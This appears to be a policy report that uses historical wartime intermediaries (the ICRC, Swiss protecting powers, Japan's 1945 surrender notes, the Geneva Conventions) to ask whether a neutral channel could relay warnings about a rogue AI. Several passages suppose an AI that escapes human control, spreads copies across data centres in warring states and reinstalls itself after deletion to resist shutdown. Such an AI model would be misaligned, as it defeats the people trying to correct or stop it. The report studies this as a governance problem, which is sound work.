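# Neutral intermediaries between warring states, and whether one could carry warnings of a rogue AI

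## What a neutral intermediary does, and what a rogue AI warning would ask of it

A neutral intermediary is a state or organisation that stays out of a war and carries messages, checks claims or holds guarantees between the states fighting it (the belligerents). The best-known examples are Switzerland among states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) among organisations. The ICRC is a private Swiss body with duties under the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in wartime. Soon after its founding, during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, it set up an agency in Basel through which the two sides exchanged information on prisoners. In a history of its work as an intermediary, the ICRC counts 283 instances of such work in its annual reports for 2010 to 2019, excluding anything it did in confidence.

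Artificial intelligence may give neutral intermediaries a new use. An AI system that had escaped human control could run on computers in several countries at once, and two of those countries might be at war. One of them would then need to warn the other and ask it to switch machines off. A neutral relay for such warnings is so far hypothetical, but the record of real wartime intermediaries gives some idea of how it would fare.

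### Why enemies need a third party

Governments ordinarily talk through embassies. An embassy represents its state, protects its citizens, negotiates with the host government, and reports on what it observes there. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction to the treaty of that name, treats these functions as unchanged by modern communications. The treaty itself, the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), lets embassy staff write home in cipher and bars the host from opening their diplomatic bag. War usually ends this. Article 44 requires the host to help enemy diplomats leave as early as possible, even during armed conflict. Each belligerent then loses a protected channel to the other, along with the people who could tell how a message was received.

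Ministers of warring states can still telephone each other, but a call may look like weakness to the enemy and to the public at home. In a statement reprinted in the UN's 1992 handbook on settling disputes between states, a UN Secretary-General argued that no party need think it weak to listen to a cogent argument, provided that negotiators respect everyone's vital interests. He added that each side must feel it will lose nothing by responding to an offer of help. His reassurance suggests that governments often worry about looking weak.

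A third party makes it somewhat easier for warring governments to talk. Under Article 3 of the 1907 Hague *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, states outside a conflict have the right to offer help even during the fighting, and neither belligerent may treat the offer as an unfriendly act. Article 7 adds that accepting mediation does not halt military operations unless the parties agree that it should. A government can therefore receive a neutral envoy while its army keeps advancing, and truthfully tell its people that it has conceded nothing.

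Each side in a war gains when its enemy acts on something false, so each has a motive to lie and knows that the other has one too. An honest warning and a trick can look the same on paper. Article 9 of the Hague rules recommends international commissions of inquiry to settle disputed facts, but only in disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests", which excludes nearly everything wars are fought over. Anyone who settles a question of fact between enemies also has to understand the equipment involved. The commissions that sat under the Hague rules investigated naval incidents, and the United Nations notes that governments therefore staffed them mainly with senior naval officers and jurists.

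### Good offices, mediation and guarantees

Diplomats use several terms loosely for third-party help. "Good offices" has no single internationally recognised definition, according to *Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority*, a guide from the United Nations University's policy research centre (UNU-CPR). The Hague convention treats good offices and mediation as interchangeable. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Good offices* (2026) applies the term to nearly everything the Swiss government does for states in conflict, including hosting conferences.

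It is more helpful here to define good offices narrowly, as helping two sides communicate without proposing any terms. A mediator also proposes terms of its own. The Swiss ministry makes the same distinction, but uses the word "facilitation" when Switzerland brings the parties to the table and stays out of the discussion. In practice a go-between may drift from one role into the other as a dispute develops, and the United Nations concedes that it can be hard to say where good offices ended and mediation began.

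Outsiders tend to credit a messenger with more influence than it has. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, attention in Switzerland turned to the country's role in passing official American messages to Tehran. "Switzerland is essentially a postman," Laurent Goetschel, who directs the research institute Swisspeace, told the journalist Giannis Mavris. Mavris reported in *'Crown jewel' or diplomatic relic?* that Switzerland sometimes explains the context when it delivers a message, but has mediated only occasionally, on narrow matters such as prisoner exchanges. Swiss consular officials had no advance warning of the attack.

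A guarantor holds money, or certifies that a side has done what it promised, so that neither belligerent has to act first on trust. If A will release prisoners only after B pays, and B will pay only after A releases them, a bank in a third country can take B's money and pay it to A when the prisoners arrive. The guarantor does not have to propose the bargain or have an opinion of it, but both sides must trust it with something they would hate to lose.

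### The two kinds of protecting power

A protecting power is a state that looks after another state's interests in a hostile country, with the consent of both. The term covers two jobs, which the Swiss call the Vienna mandate and the Geneva mandate.

The Vienna mandate is diplomatic and rests on Articles 45 and 46 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. When two states break off relations, Article 45 allows the departing state to entrust its embassy building, its interests and its citizens to a third state acceptable to the host. Article 46 allows a state to temporarily protect the interests of another that has no mission in the country, if the host has agreed beforehand. Neither article requires the states to be at war. The US State Department's manual for American diplomats (2006) listed Switzerland as protecting power for the United States in Cuba and Iran, and Sweden and Germany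 in North Korea.

Much of an intermediary's work is routine. In 2014, Swiss Review, a magazine for Swiss citizens abroad, described Switzerland's mandate to represent the United States in Iran. Ten employees worked in offices separate from the Swiss embassy and supported about 10,000 registered American and dual citizens. Most consular business passed between Tehran and the US embassy in Berne through a section of the Swiss foreign ministry. But the mandate can also keep a discreet political channel open. Switzerland had six protecting-power mandates in 2014 and eight in February 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs.

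The Geneva mandate applies in wartime, under humanitarian law. The ICRC's online casebook defines a protecting power as a state outside the conflict that one belligerent designates, that the enemy accepts, and that agrees to carry out the tasks the Geneva Conventions assign to it. A typical task is visiting prisoner-of-war camps. If the belligerents cannot agree on a state, the ICRC or another impartial humanitarian organisation should act as a substitute, doing a protecting power's humanitarian work without becoming one. States have almost stopped appointing protecting powers of this kind, and the ICRC does most of the remaining work.

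Even a properly appointed protecting power cannot go wherever it likes, because it must take account of the "imperative necessities of security" of the state where it works, a limit that the US State Department reproduces in its manual. A host that objects to a visit can therefore cite security.

Neither mandate mentions AI, but a warning about a runaway system would seem to fit more easily under the Vienna mandate, since a state can send official messages on any subject through its protecting power. The Geneva mandate exists to protect people whom war has put in an enemy's power, so a request to switch off a data centre has no obvious place in it.

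### Three jobs, all resting on consent

Intermediaries do three jobs in war: they carry messages, check claims, and guarantee that the parties keep their commitments. Identifying which of these an intermediary did in a given war is more useful than going by its title, which is a poor guide to what it did.

A neutral intermediary also carries unwelcome messages. In the First World War the ICRC passed on many complaints between belligerents about bombed medical installations, sunk hospital ships and the illegal internment of medical staff. It could do so without deciding whether the complaints were true. Passing on these complaints is probably the nearest ICRC precedent for relaying a statement that something dangerous is happening on the enemy's side.

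Checking a claim requires more of an intermediary, because it has to see the evidence for itself. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the ICRC proposed that its delegates inspect Soviet ships travelling to and from the Caribbean to make sure they carried no weapons. Washington and Moscow settled the crisis before any inspection took place, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. According to the ICRC's own history, the organisation later let people think the United Nations had made the request, when the ICRC had quietly offered its services.

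Guaranteeing performance is the most demanding of the three, because the bargain then depends partly on the intermediary's own conduct. The ICRC did a modest version of this in October 2020, when it organised eleven flights between five airports in Yemen and Saudi Arabia that took more than 1,000 detainees home in two days. The parties had taken months to agree. Because one neutral body ran the whole operation, from planning to follow-up, each side faced less risk of releasing its prisoners and getting none back. This was not a full guarantee, since the ICRC held no money and could not have punished a side that cheated.

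All three jobs require consent. The ICRC's *Neutral intermediary*, an outline of the role, states that the organisation can act only with the agreement of the parties. Good offices also require consent, and under the Hague convention a mediator's task ends as soon as either side declares the proposed terms unacceptable. Refusals have been fairly common. In the Sino-Indian conflict of 1962–63, one side asked for the ICRC as an intermediary and the other turned it down. North Vietnam never accepted it as an intermediary for American prisoners. Communist governments in general regarded the ICRC as a Western organisation, although it considered itself neutral.

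Some of an intermediary's tasks also require more consent from governments than others. A government gives up little by receiving a message. It gives up more when it admits inspectors to a ship or a camp, and more again when it entrusts money or prisoners to someone else. Fewer governments would probably agree to the more demanding tasks.

After the Cuban crisis, the ICRC set conditions for lending its good offices in a similar emergency. Nuclear war must threaten the peace, the United Nations must have declared itself unable to intervene, the mission must be effective and consistent with Red Cross principles, and all parties must approve it on the ICRC's terms. Read literally, these conditions would exclude an emergency caused by a rogue AI unless it also raised a danger of nuclear war. The requirement that all parties approve would be harder to meet quickly.

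### A warning from A to B

In this report, a rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or state and resists or evades attempts to stop it. This definition deliberately excludes an AI weapon that does what a general wants, however much it destroys, and a hacking tool used by a criminal gang. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, uses the broader idea of loss of control, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. A system could meet that description without evading anyone.

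A detection claim is one state's statement that it has found a rogue AI, with any evidence it offers. In a shutdown request, one state asks another to switch off named computers, models or network links. The two are separate, since a state might make a detection claim and ask for nothing, or request a shutdown and refuse to explain how it knows there is a rogue AI.

In an invented case, states A and B are at war and have closed their embassies. Technicians in A, tracing a fault in a government data centre, find copies of an AI model that nobody there installed. They delete the copies, but new ones arrive over the network. They follow the traffic to other machines in A and to several data centres in B, one of which also handles supplies for B's army. A can delete the copies on its own territory, but it cannot reach the machines in B without attacking them, and as long as copies run there,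 the system can keep returning to A.

A would have to convey at least the following:

1. What it found, in enough technical detail for B's engineers to look for the system themselves.
2. Why it believes that nobody controls the system, A's own military and intelligence services included.
3. Which computers, models or network links in B are involved.
4. What it wants B to switch off, by when, and whether everything must go down at the same moment.
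5. What A is doing about the copies on its own side.

Some of this information is risky to share. A list of infected machines in B would reveal how far A can see into B's networks, and B's generals may take it for a list of targets. A sample of the system would be the most convincing evidence, but B has good reason to fear opening a file from an enemy.

Before B acts, it has to believe several things about the message and about A:

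- The message comes from A's government, and nobody altered it on the way.
- The system exists and is running on the machines that A named.
- No state is directing it. If A is, this is an attack. If one of B's own secret services is, the officials reading the message may not know.
- A will not use the shutdown to strike while B's army supply system is dark.
- A will shut down its own copies too.

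An intermediary that only carries messages can help with the first of these by vouching for where the message came from. B can investigate the second itself because the machines are on its own soil, so it is better placed than a government trying to learn how an enemy treats its prisoners. It is much harder to determine whether anyone is directing the system. Somani and colleagues found that in July 2025 governments lacked a common framework for analysing loss of control, a consensus on the best warning signs, and a clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Two competent teams could study the same logs and honestly disagree. To trust A's promises, B would want somebody to check the machines in A and some guarantee against a strike, and A would have to consent to both.

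Even a message that B's leaders would believe has to reach the right people. Article 41 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* requires embassies to conduct their official business with the host's foreign ministry, or another ministry that the two states have agreed on, and a protecting power would normally deliver its messages there too. The official who receives the message cannot cut the power to a data centre. A message's latency is the time it takes to reach someone able to act on it, and for B this includes the time the foreign ministry takes to find out who runs those machines.

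## Japan's surrender in 1945, carried by Switzerland and Sweden

Japan surrendered in August 1945 by exchanging notes with the Allies through two neutral governments, Switzerland and Sweden. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the United States, Britain and China had demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. Between 6 and 9 August, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan. On the night of 9 August, with the Japanese government deadlocked, Emperor Hirohito decided to accept the Potsdam terms on the understanding that the throne would keep its powers. The Foreign Ministry then had to tell the Allies of his decision, but it had no embassy in Washington, London or Chungking, China's wartime capital.

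Japan had already made a poor choice of intermediary that summer when it asked the Soviet Union, then neutral towards Japan, to mediate. Hasegawa (2005) argues in *Racing the Enemy* that Stalin used these overtures to prolong the war until Soviet troops could join it. When Japan's ambassador in Moscow finally got a meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 8 August, Molotov read out a declaration of war. According to Wiley's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945*, a US National Security Agency history, the ambassador's coded warning never reached Tokyo. The Japanese learned of the invasion from a Moscow radio broadcast.

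Switzerland had less at stake and more experience. It held up to 219 protecting-power mandates at the end of the war, according to Swissinfo (2025). It looked after American interests in Japan and, according to a telegram from US Secretary of State James F. Byrnes, had recently taken on Japanese interests in the United States. But it had no diplomatic relations with Moscow, which is probably why Japan sent its notes for the United States and China through Bern and those for Britain and the Soviet Union through Stockholm.

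The Americans did not especially admire the Swiss at the time, but they trusted Swiss diplomats to pass on a text accurately, which was all they needed from them. The United States had blacklisted Swiss firms for supplying Germany and frozen Swiss assets, as Mertens recounts in *Franz Fassbind, Walter Stucki und die Kapitulation Japans 1945*, a study based on Swiss government files.

### The offer of 10 August

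Early in the morning of 10 August, Tokyo cabled its surrender offer to Bern and Stockholm. Accounts differ on which neutral reached Washington first. Wiley writes that the Swiss legation had the official offer shortly before noon, while Hasegawa writes that President Truman told the cabinet at two o'clock that it had come from Sweden. The times of receipt in the US State Department's list of diplomatic papers, *The surrender of Japan*, suggest that Sweden was first. A telegram from the American minister in Stockholm arrived at 11:45 a.m., about seventeen hours after the cables left Tokyo, and the one from Bern arrived at 5:29 p.m. Swissinfo also reports that the Japanese minister went to the Swiss foreign ministry in the evening, when it was already afternoon in Washington.

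The later arrival of that telegram mattered less because the Swiss had already cabled the offer to their own legation in Washington, as Harrison, the American minister in Bern, reported in the text reprinted in *America at war! (1941-1945)*. Max Grässli, the Swiss chargé d'affaires in Washington, put the offer into a formal note to Byrnes the same day.

Translation caused trouble at once. The cable to Stockholm was in Japanese, with a promise that the official English text would follow. In the meantime, the legation made its own English version. A British telegram in NZETC's *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45* reproduces that version, in which Japan accepted the terms provided they contained no "request for change of sovereignty of His Majesty the Emperor". The official text ruled out "any demand which prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty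 as a sovereign ruler".

In the second wording, Japan was asking for much more. Joseph Ballantine, a Japan specialist at the State Department, objected to it as soon as it came over the radio, because the emperor's prerogatives "include everything", command of the armed forces among them. Byrnes had at first leaned towards accepting the offer, and Hasegawa credits Ballantine and two colleagues with changing his mind. Someone reading only the Stockholm version might well have missed the problem.

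### Nineteen hours to agree, nineteen to deliver

Byrnes had a draft reply by noon on 10 August and sent it to London, Chungking and Moscow at 3:45 p.m. The British asked that the emperor not have to sign the surrender in person. Molotov wanted to answer the next day, but the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, insisted on an answer that night and got one at two in the morning. The Soviet interpreter said "candidate" where the Russian text had "candidacy", and Harriman had to explain the difference to Washington in a telegram also reprinted in *America at war! (1941-1945)*.

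A State Department official left the agreed reply with Grässli on the morning of 11 August. At 10:46 a colleague, Matthews, telephoned to say that Washington expected a prompt answer, and recorded the call in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*. The Allies had taken nineteen hours to agree on the text, and the reply took almost exactly as long to reach the Foreign Ministry in Tokyo.

The Swiss and Japanese files show where that time went. The reply took a little over five hours to get from Washington to Bern. The Swiss handed it to the Japanese minister, Shunichi Kase, twenty minutes after it arrived, and Kase's telegram left two hours later. The last leg, by radio to Tokyo, took more than eleven hours. Mertens found that the Japanese station asked for a repeat and confirmed a good copy only the next morning, Swiss time. The telegram in the National Diet Library's *Records of Negotiations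 Related to the Acceptance of the Potsdam Declaration* (2003) is marked as plain language, so coding cannot explain this delay.

Coding did slow other legs of the relay. The writer Franz Fassbind based a radio script partly on an interview with Walter Stucki, the senior official at the Swiss foreign ministry. In it, Stucki explains that ciphers made delay unavoidable, and that relaying other governments' messages in cipher also gave outsiders a chance to break the Swiss code. To save time, he kept several offices on standby and alerted the American legation whenever a telegram came in. The script is flattering to Stucki, who checked it before broadcast, but Mertens compared it with the archives and found its timings mostly right.

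Several coded telegrams reached the Japanese legation on 14 August, and Stucki could not tell whether Tokyo's answer was among them. At 6:50 p.m. Kase telephoned to say that it had come and the legation was decoding it. Kase handed over the text at 8:10, and Harrison had it fifteen minutes later. Dodis' *Übergabe der japanischen Antwort zur Potsdamer Deklaration* (1997), from the published Swiss diplomatic documents, confirms the time of Kase's handover. The Swiss cable to Washington left at 9:12 and had fully arrived at the New York receiving station within ten minutes.

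| Event | Local time | Time in Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| News of Japan's offer reaches Truman by radio | Washington, 10 August, 07:33 | 10 August, 20:33 |
| Official report arrives from Stockholm | Washington, 10 August, 11:45 | 11 August, 00:45 |
| Byrnes sends the draft reply to the Allies | Washington, 10 August, 15:45 | 11 August, 04:45 |
| Grässli has the agreed reply | Washington, 11 August, by 10:46 | 11 August, by 23:46 |
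| American radio begins broadcasting the reply | Washington, 11 August, about 12:00 | 12 August, about 01:00 |
| The reply reaches Bern | Bern, 11 August, 21:05 | 12 August, 05:05 |
| Kase's telegram leaves Bern | Bern, 11 August, 23:24 | 12 August, 07:24 |
| The reply reaches the Foreign Ministry | Tokyo, 12 August, 18:40 | 12 August, 18:40 |
| Kase hands over the final acceptance | Bern, 14 August, 20:10 | 15 August, 04:10 |
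| The Swiss cable leaves for Washington | Bern, 14 August, 21:12 | 15 August, 05:12 |
| The American ceasefire instructions leave Bern | Bern, 15 August, 04:30 | 15 August, 12:30 |
| The instructions reach Tokyo | Tokyo, 16 August, 10:30 | 16 August, 10:30 |

### Faster news, and why it was not enough

Both capitals usually knew what was in a note well before they received it. Two journalists at Domei, Japan's official news agency, feared that the army would get the decision of 10 August reversed. The military censored news sent by short-wave radio, so they transmitted theirs in Morse code, three times before the censors stopped them. Truman had the news four hours before the telegram from Stockholm. As for the American reply, Byrnes told the War Department that American stations had been broadcasting the substance of both notes since noon on 11 August. Anyone listening in Tokyo could have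 known the reply more than seventeen hours before the Foreign Ministry logged it.

The United States also read much of Japan's coded traffic. It had long been decoding Japanese diplomatic cables, according to the US Energy Department's history on OSTI, and knew of the approach to Moscow while it was under way. But the messages decoded in August conflicted. Some informed Japan's envoys in Asia that the government had offered to surrender. Others, which Wiley quotes, were military orders to fight on, and on 12 August the army's vice chief of staff promised to continue "to the bitter end" unless the Allies met Japan's condition.

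The public news from Tokyo was also inconsistent. On the day Domei sent out the surrender offer, junior officers gave the Japanese press a statement, issued in the name of the army minister, Korechika Anami, that called for continuing the war. Either message could have been government policy. Hasegawa finds it frightening to think that the Americans might have picked up the army's statement first.

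Truman had Byrnes start drafting a reply as soon as the radio news came in, but did not send one until the offer arrived through diplomatic channels. Earlier in 1945 several Japanese officials in Europe had approached American intelligence about peace, mostly on their own initiative. A CIA review of those contacts concludes that they had at most tacit approval from Tokyo and did not lead to the August notes. Kase's official note established that the offer came from the Japanese government, which could not easily disown it afterwards.

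The Swiss channel also established an official text. Kase told the Swiss that only the English version was official, so everyone could debate the same wording. The reply was equally formal. The US State Department's *Secretary of State's Reply to Japan's Qualified Acceptance of Surrender* (1945) shows that Byrnes addressed it to Grässli, for transmission to the Japanese government, on behalf of four named governments. An intercepted cable, however accurate, could not replace these formal messages, because its sender had not addressed it to Washington and answering it would have revealed that the Americans could read the code.

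The fast channels gave each government time to prepare before it committed itself through the slow one. A neutral relay for AI warnings might work the same way. Engineers could start searching after an unofficial alert, while their government waited for a message it could attribute to the enemy.

### What "subject to" meant

The Allies replied that from the moment of surrender the emperor's authority "shall be subject to the Supreme Commander of the Allied Powers", and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their form of government. They did not say whether the emperor could stay. According to Wiley, everyone in Truman's cabinet thought the reply would reassure the Japanese.

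The wording of the American reply nearly wrecked the surrender in Tokyo. The Foreign Ministry translated "subject to" with a phrase meaning that the emperor's authority would be restricted. Army officers working from the American broadcast preferred a word closer to "subordinate", and argued that no loyal subject could accept it. The cabinet turned against the reply on the afternoon of 12 August. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, helped for once by the slowness of the Swiss route, got the decision postponed because the official text had not yet arrived, which gave those who wanted peace more time.

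The Swiss could not clarify the phrase themselves, because they had agreed to carry the text, and explaining it would have meant guessing what Byrnes intended. Asking Washington to clarify would have taken another day or two at the speed messages were travelling that week, and the Americans had left the emperor's future vague on purpose. A shutdown request could run into the same difficulty, since "switch off", "isolate" and "disconnect" are different instructions to an engineer but may not stay distinct in translation.

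### The war in the meantime

The fighting continued while the notes were in transit. At the White House on 10 August, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, proposed an immediate halt to the bombing, and the Secretary of the Navy agreed. Yet hundreds of American bombers attacked Japan on 14 August. According to a British embassy telegram of the same day, described in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), Truman was considering a third atomic bomb hours before the acceptance arrived. Molotov had told Harriman that the Soviet advance, by then 170 kilometres into Manchuria, would continue.

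Byrnes knew that the Japanese government had not told its people about its offer to surrender, and asked for leaflets to be dropped over Japan to publicise it. One reached Marquis Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, on the palace grounds. Kido realised that soldiers who learned of the negotiations this way might revolt, and took the leaflet straight to the emperor, who called the conference at which he overruled the military chiefs.

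Some officers revolted anyway. On the night of 14 August, Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to bring the guards division in Tokyo into a coup. Its commander, General Mori, refused, and Hatanaka shot him dead. According to Wiley, Hatanaka then used Mori's seal to authenticate an order sending the regiments to the palace. More than a thousand soldiers cordoned it off, and rebels searched for the recordings of the emperor's surrender speech, which was to be broadcast the next day, but did not find them. The coup had collapsed by morning, largely because Anami and the other senior commanders would not join it.

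Kase handed the acceptance to Stucki at 4:10 a.m. Tokyo time, before the coup was over. The note was genuine and the Swiss handled it perfectly, but they could not tell from it whether the Japanese government still controlled its capital. Similarly, if an enemy promised to shut down its computers, a neutral could confirm that the promise was genuine without knowing whether the computers' operators would obey.

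Tokyo was also unsure how quickly it could stop its forces. It had more than three million men overseas, and in a further note sent through Switzerland, also in the National Diet Library file, it asked for time because orders would be slow to reach units in remote places. The American instructions to cease hostilities then took 22 hours to get from Bern to Tokyo, longer than any earlier leg. They arrived the day after the emperor's radio broadcast, which was the main reason Japanese forces stopped fighting. The Americans intercepted messages from Japanese units between China and Java reporting that they would obey. Soviet forces went on to seize the Kuril Islands, finishing on 5 September.

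## Protecting powers in the 1949 Geneva Conventions and why states stopped appointing them

As a protecting power, Switzerland carried Japan's notes and also sent diplomats into prisoner-of-war camps to see how each side treated its captives. In 1949 governments set out this inspection role in four new Geneva Conventions, in more detail than ever before, but they then almost entirely stopped appointing protecting powers. A neutral relay for AI warnings would need belligerents to agree to a similar intermediary, so the reasons they stopped agreeing matter here.

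### What happened to prisoners in the Second World War

About 70 per cent of prisoners in the Second World War were beyond the reach of neutral third-party protection, according to Wylie and Crossland (2016) in *The Korean War and the post-war prisoners of war (POW) regime, 1945-1956*. The reasons were mainly political. Germany dismissed Sweden's efforts to protect Polish prisoners on the grounds that Poland no longer existed. The Soviet Union tried to enlist Sweden after July 1941 but failed, with disastrous results for prisoners on both sides of the eastern front. Japan generally denied outside help to non-western prisoners.

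Neutrals did some good where they had access. Until December 1941, American diplomats in Berlin lodged protests on Britain's behalf, and most of the protests received satisfactory replies. The Swiss later represented Britain and Germany to each other and helped avert several crises over prisoners. Even the Nazi government sometimes behaved better because it cared what inspectors would report, though it still executed Allied airmen after a mass escape in 1944.

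Unlike most governments, the Soviet Union did not come out of the war believing in protecting powers. It had fought without one, and it refused to accept that Switzerland was neutral because of real and perceived Swiss collaboration with Germany. When Switzerland tried to restore relations in late 1944, the Soviet government publicly rebuffed it, and the Swiss foreign minister resigned soon afterwards. Britain and Germany had trusted the same Swiss diplomats throughout the war, but a state that is neutral in law can still be useless as an intermediary if one belligerent doubts its neutrality.

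### How an appointment works

The four Conventions cover wounded soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. They share four articles on outside supervision.

| First to Third Conventions | Fourth Convention | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | Article 9 | Protecting powers and their supervision of the belligerents |
| Article 9 | Article 10 | Humanitarian work by the ICRC and similar bodies |
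| Article 10 | Article 11 | Who takes over when there is no protecting power |
| Article 11 | Article 12 | Good offices when belligerents disagree about the Convention |

Suppose states A and B are at war and each holds some of the other's soldiers. A nominates a neutral state, C, to look after its people in B. Once C and B have both agreed, B must also approve each delegate C sends, as the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains. B then follows the same steps to protect its own people in A, and may choose C or another neutral state.

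Once in place, C has duties under 34 of the 143 articles of the Third Convention, which deals with prisoners of war, by Wylie and Crossland's count. The most important, Article 126, lets C's delegates visit every place where B holds prisoners, including the points where prisoners in transit leave and arrive. The delegates choose which places to visit and may talk to prisoners without witnesses. B cannot limit the length or frequency of visits, and can forbid one only for imperative military necessity, as an exceptional and temporary measure.

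B must also report some events to C without waiting for a visit. If a guard kills or seriously injures a prisoner, Article 121 requires B to hold an official inquiry at once and send C a report with the witnesses' statements. B must tell C at least three weeks before it puts a prisoner on trial, and may not carry out a death sentence until six months after C has received the details. C also supervises the distribution of relief supplies and makes sure that the army does not divert them.

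At the 1949 conference, the Soviet Union wanted to forbid protecting powers from infringing a state's sovereignty or acting against its security or military requirements. Most delegations thought this unnecessary, since a state that ratified the Conventions had freely accepted the supervision. The delegates compromised on a clause about "imperative necessities of security", which lets the state holding the prisoners decide what its security requires.

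Article 11 also requires protecting powers to offer their good offices when the warring states disagree about what the Convention means, and allows them to propose a meeting on neutral territory. This provision comes closest to having a neutral help enemies settle a technical dispute. But it covers only disputes about protected people, so a quarrel over who controls a computer system would not qualify.

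### What happens when there is no protecting power

The drafters expected some appointments to fail. If prisoners have no protecting power, Article 10 requires the state holding them to ask a neutral state, or an impartial and efficient organisation, to take on all of a protecting power's duties. If that fails too, the state must ask an organisation such as the ICRC to take on the humanitarian duties alone, or accept its offer to do so.

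Article 10 also forbids states to bypass the rules through an agreement with a government that has lost its freedom to negotiate because of military events. This closed a loophole from the Second World War, when Germany let Georges Scapini, a Vichy minister, represent 1.8 million French prisoners although Vichy depended on Germany.

Separately from this fallback order, the ICRC has a right of humanitarian initiative. Under Article 9, the Conventions do not prevent the ICRC or another impartial humanitarian organisation from doing humanitarian work with the consent of the parties. The ICRC can therefore offer its services uninvited, and a government may refuse the offer but cannot reasonably treat it as interference. If a rogue AI were disabling hospitals or water supplies, the ICRC could probably justify on these grounds an offer to carry a warning. A warning about copies of the AI in a military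 data centre would be harder to describe as humanitarian.

The Soviet Union weakened the fallback when it signed by entering a reservation, a formal statement that it would not be bound by part of the treaty. Nine other governments, most of them its allies, did much the same. Under the reservation, a state holding prisoners could not bring in a replacement unless the prisoners' own government consented. The fallback was meant for cases where the two sides could not agree on a protecting power, but the reservation made it depend on their agreement again. American officials worried that in a war with the Soviet Union, Washington would have to find a neutral for its Soviet prisoners and Moscow could refuse to recognise it. Moscow could meanwhile propose a satellite state that it had kept out of the fighting for the purpose.

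Governments tried to repair the system in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Conventions. Its Article 5 grew out of an article on appointing protecting powers in the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973). If the belligerents have not appointed a protecting power, the ICRC must offer its good offices. It may ask one side to list at least five states it would accept as its own protecting power, and ask the other to list at least five it would accept as the first side's protecting power. The lists are due within two weeks, and the ICRC then approaches any state that appears on both.

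With lists this short, two hostile governments could easily name no state in common. The ICRC may then offer to act as the substitute. The Protocol requires both sides to accept without delay, but the same paragraph makes the substitute's work subject to their consent. This timetable suits prisoners who may be in camps for years, but in a fast-moving AI emergency, the belligerents would need to have agreed on a relay beforehand.

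### The committee of thirty

France proposed a different solution in 1947 and pressed it at the 1949 conference. Its chief delegate, Cahen-Salvador, wanted a "high international committee" of thirty distinguished lawyers and elder statesmen, which would convene at the start of a conflict and supervise the Conventions itself. He had in mind a war so widespread that no neutral states would be left to act as protecting powers, and even Switzerland, where the ICRC is based, would no longer be neutral. The historian Geoffrey Best has suggested a less lofty motive, that French delegations wanted to please Moscow, which detested the ICRC. But France had proposed a similar body in 1929, so the idea was not simply a product of the Cold War.

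The conference rejected the proposed committee because delegates doubted it could operate with every country at war, which was the situation it was meant for. Its members would have had trouble meeting and no embassies to work from. The conference passed a resolution asking states to study the idea further, and lawyers were still debating it in 1964.

At a Red Cross conference in Stockholm in 1948, Harold Starr of the American Red Cross tried to replace the ICRC throughout the drafts with an unnamed "competent international body". He argued that the Soviet bloc would not sign a treaty in which the ICRC figured prominently. His proposal also failed, by ten votes to eight, and the ICRC kept its supervisory role.

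A neutral relay made up of eminent scientists would face the same difficulty. Their reputations might persuade a government to listen, but they would need secure communications and permission to enter the countries at war, which protecting powers already have through their embassies.

### Korea, the first test

War broke out in Korea in June 1950, before the new Conventions were in force. Only Switzerland had ratified them. Within weeks, the United States and North Korea both announced that they would follow the humanitarian principles behind them, but neither side tried to appoint a protecting power.

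The western governments in the UN coalition at first had two reasons for not appointing a protecting power. They called the intervention a police action, which let them apply only the parts of the Conventions they thought appropriate, and they did not want to give the North Korean regime any legitimacy. Late in 1950 China entered the war, UN forces retreated in disorder, and western governments began to worry about their own prisoners. By then the realistic candidates were the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, because only eastern bloc countries had embassies in Pyongyang. In November 1951 the UN Secretary-General asked China and North Korea to accept either a neutral state or the ICRC. The request failed, as western governments had expected.

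The ICRC did no better on its own. Between June 1950 and December 1951 it sent Pyongyang 200 communications and received replies to two. With no delegates in North Korea, it could not find out whether anyone had read its messages or press for an answer. China denied responsibility for the Chinese troops in Korea, whom it described as volunteers. A neutral intermediary carrying warnings of a rogue AI could also go unanswered, and a government could easily deny responsibility for an AI system in a similar way.

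In South Korea, ICRC delegates did visit the UN Command's camps, but the Command grew uneasy about them. General Douglas MacArthur announced in August 1950 that his forces would be guided by all four Conventions, but then quietly limited this to the one on prisoners. An American memorandum that Wylie and Crossland quote gives the reason for limiting the ICRC's role: "because of what its delegates might discover and report". The Command also tried to get the delegates' camp reports for comment before they went to New York.

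According to Wylie and Crossland, western governments learned from the Korean War that they were better off outside the protecting-power system. The ICRC, by contrast, believed that protecting powers would have eased tensions and ended the armistice talks sooner.

### The appointments since 1949

Sources disagree about how often belligerents have used the system since. According to the Practical Guide, no state has accepted the role in any conflict since the Conventions were adopted. This is wrong. Britain, France and Egypt all used protecting powers during the Suez crisis, and Wylie and Crossland count three further occasions, each of which the states involved treated as exceptional. Lawyers usually list five conflicts in all:

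- Suez, 1956: Britain and France against Egypt. Switzerland looked after British interests in Egypt.
- Bizerte, 1961: France against Tunisia, over a French naval base.
- Goa, 1961: India against Portugal, over a Portuguese colony.
- India and Pakistan, 1971. Switzerland looked after interests in both countries.
- The Falklands, 1982: Britain against Argentina.

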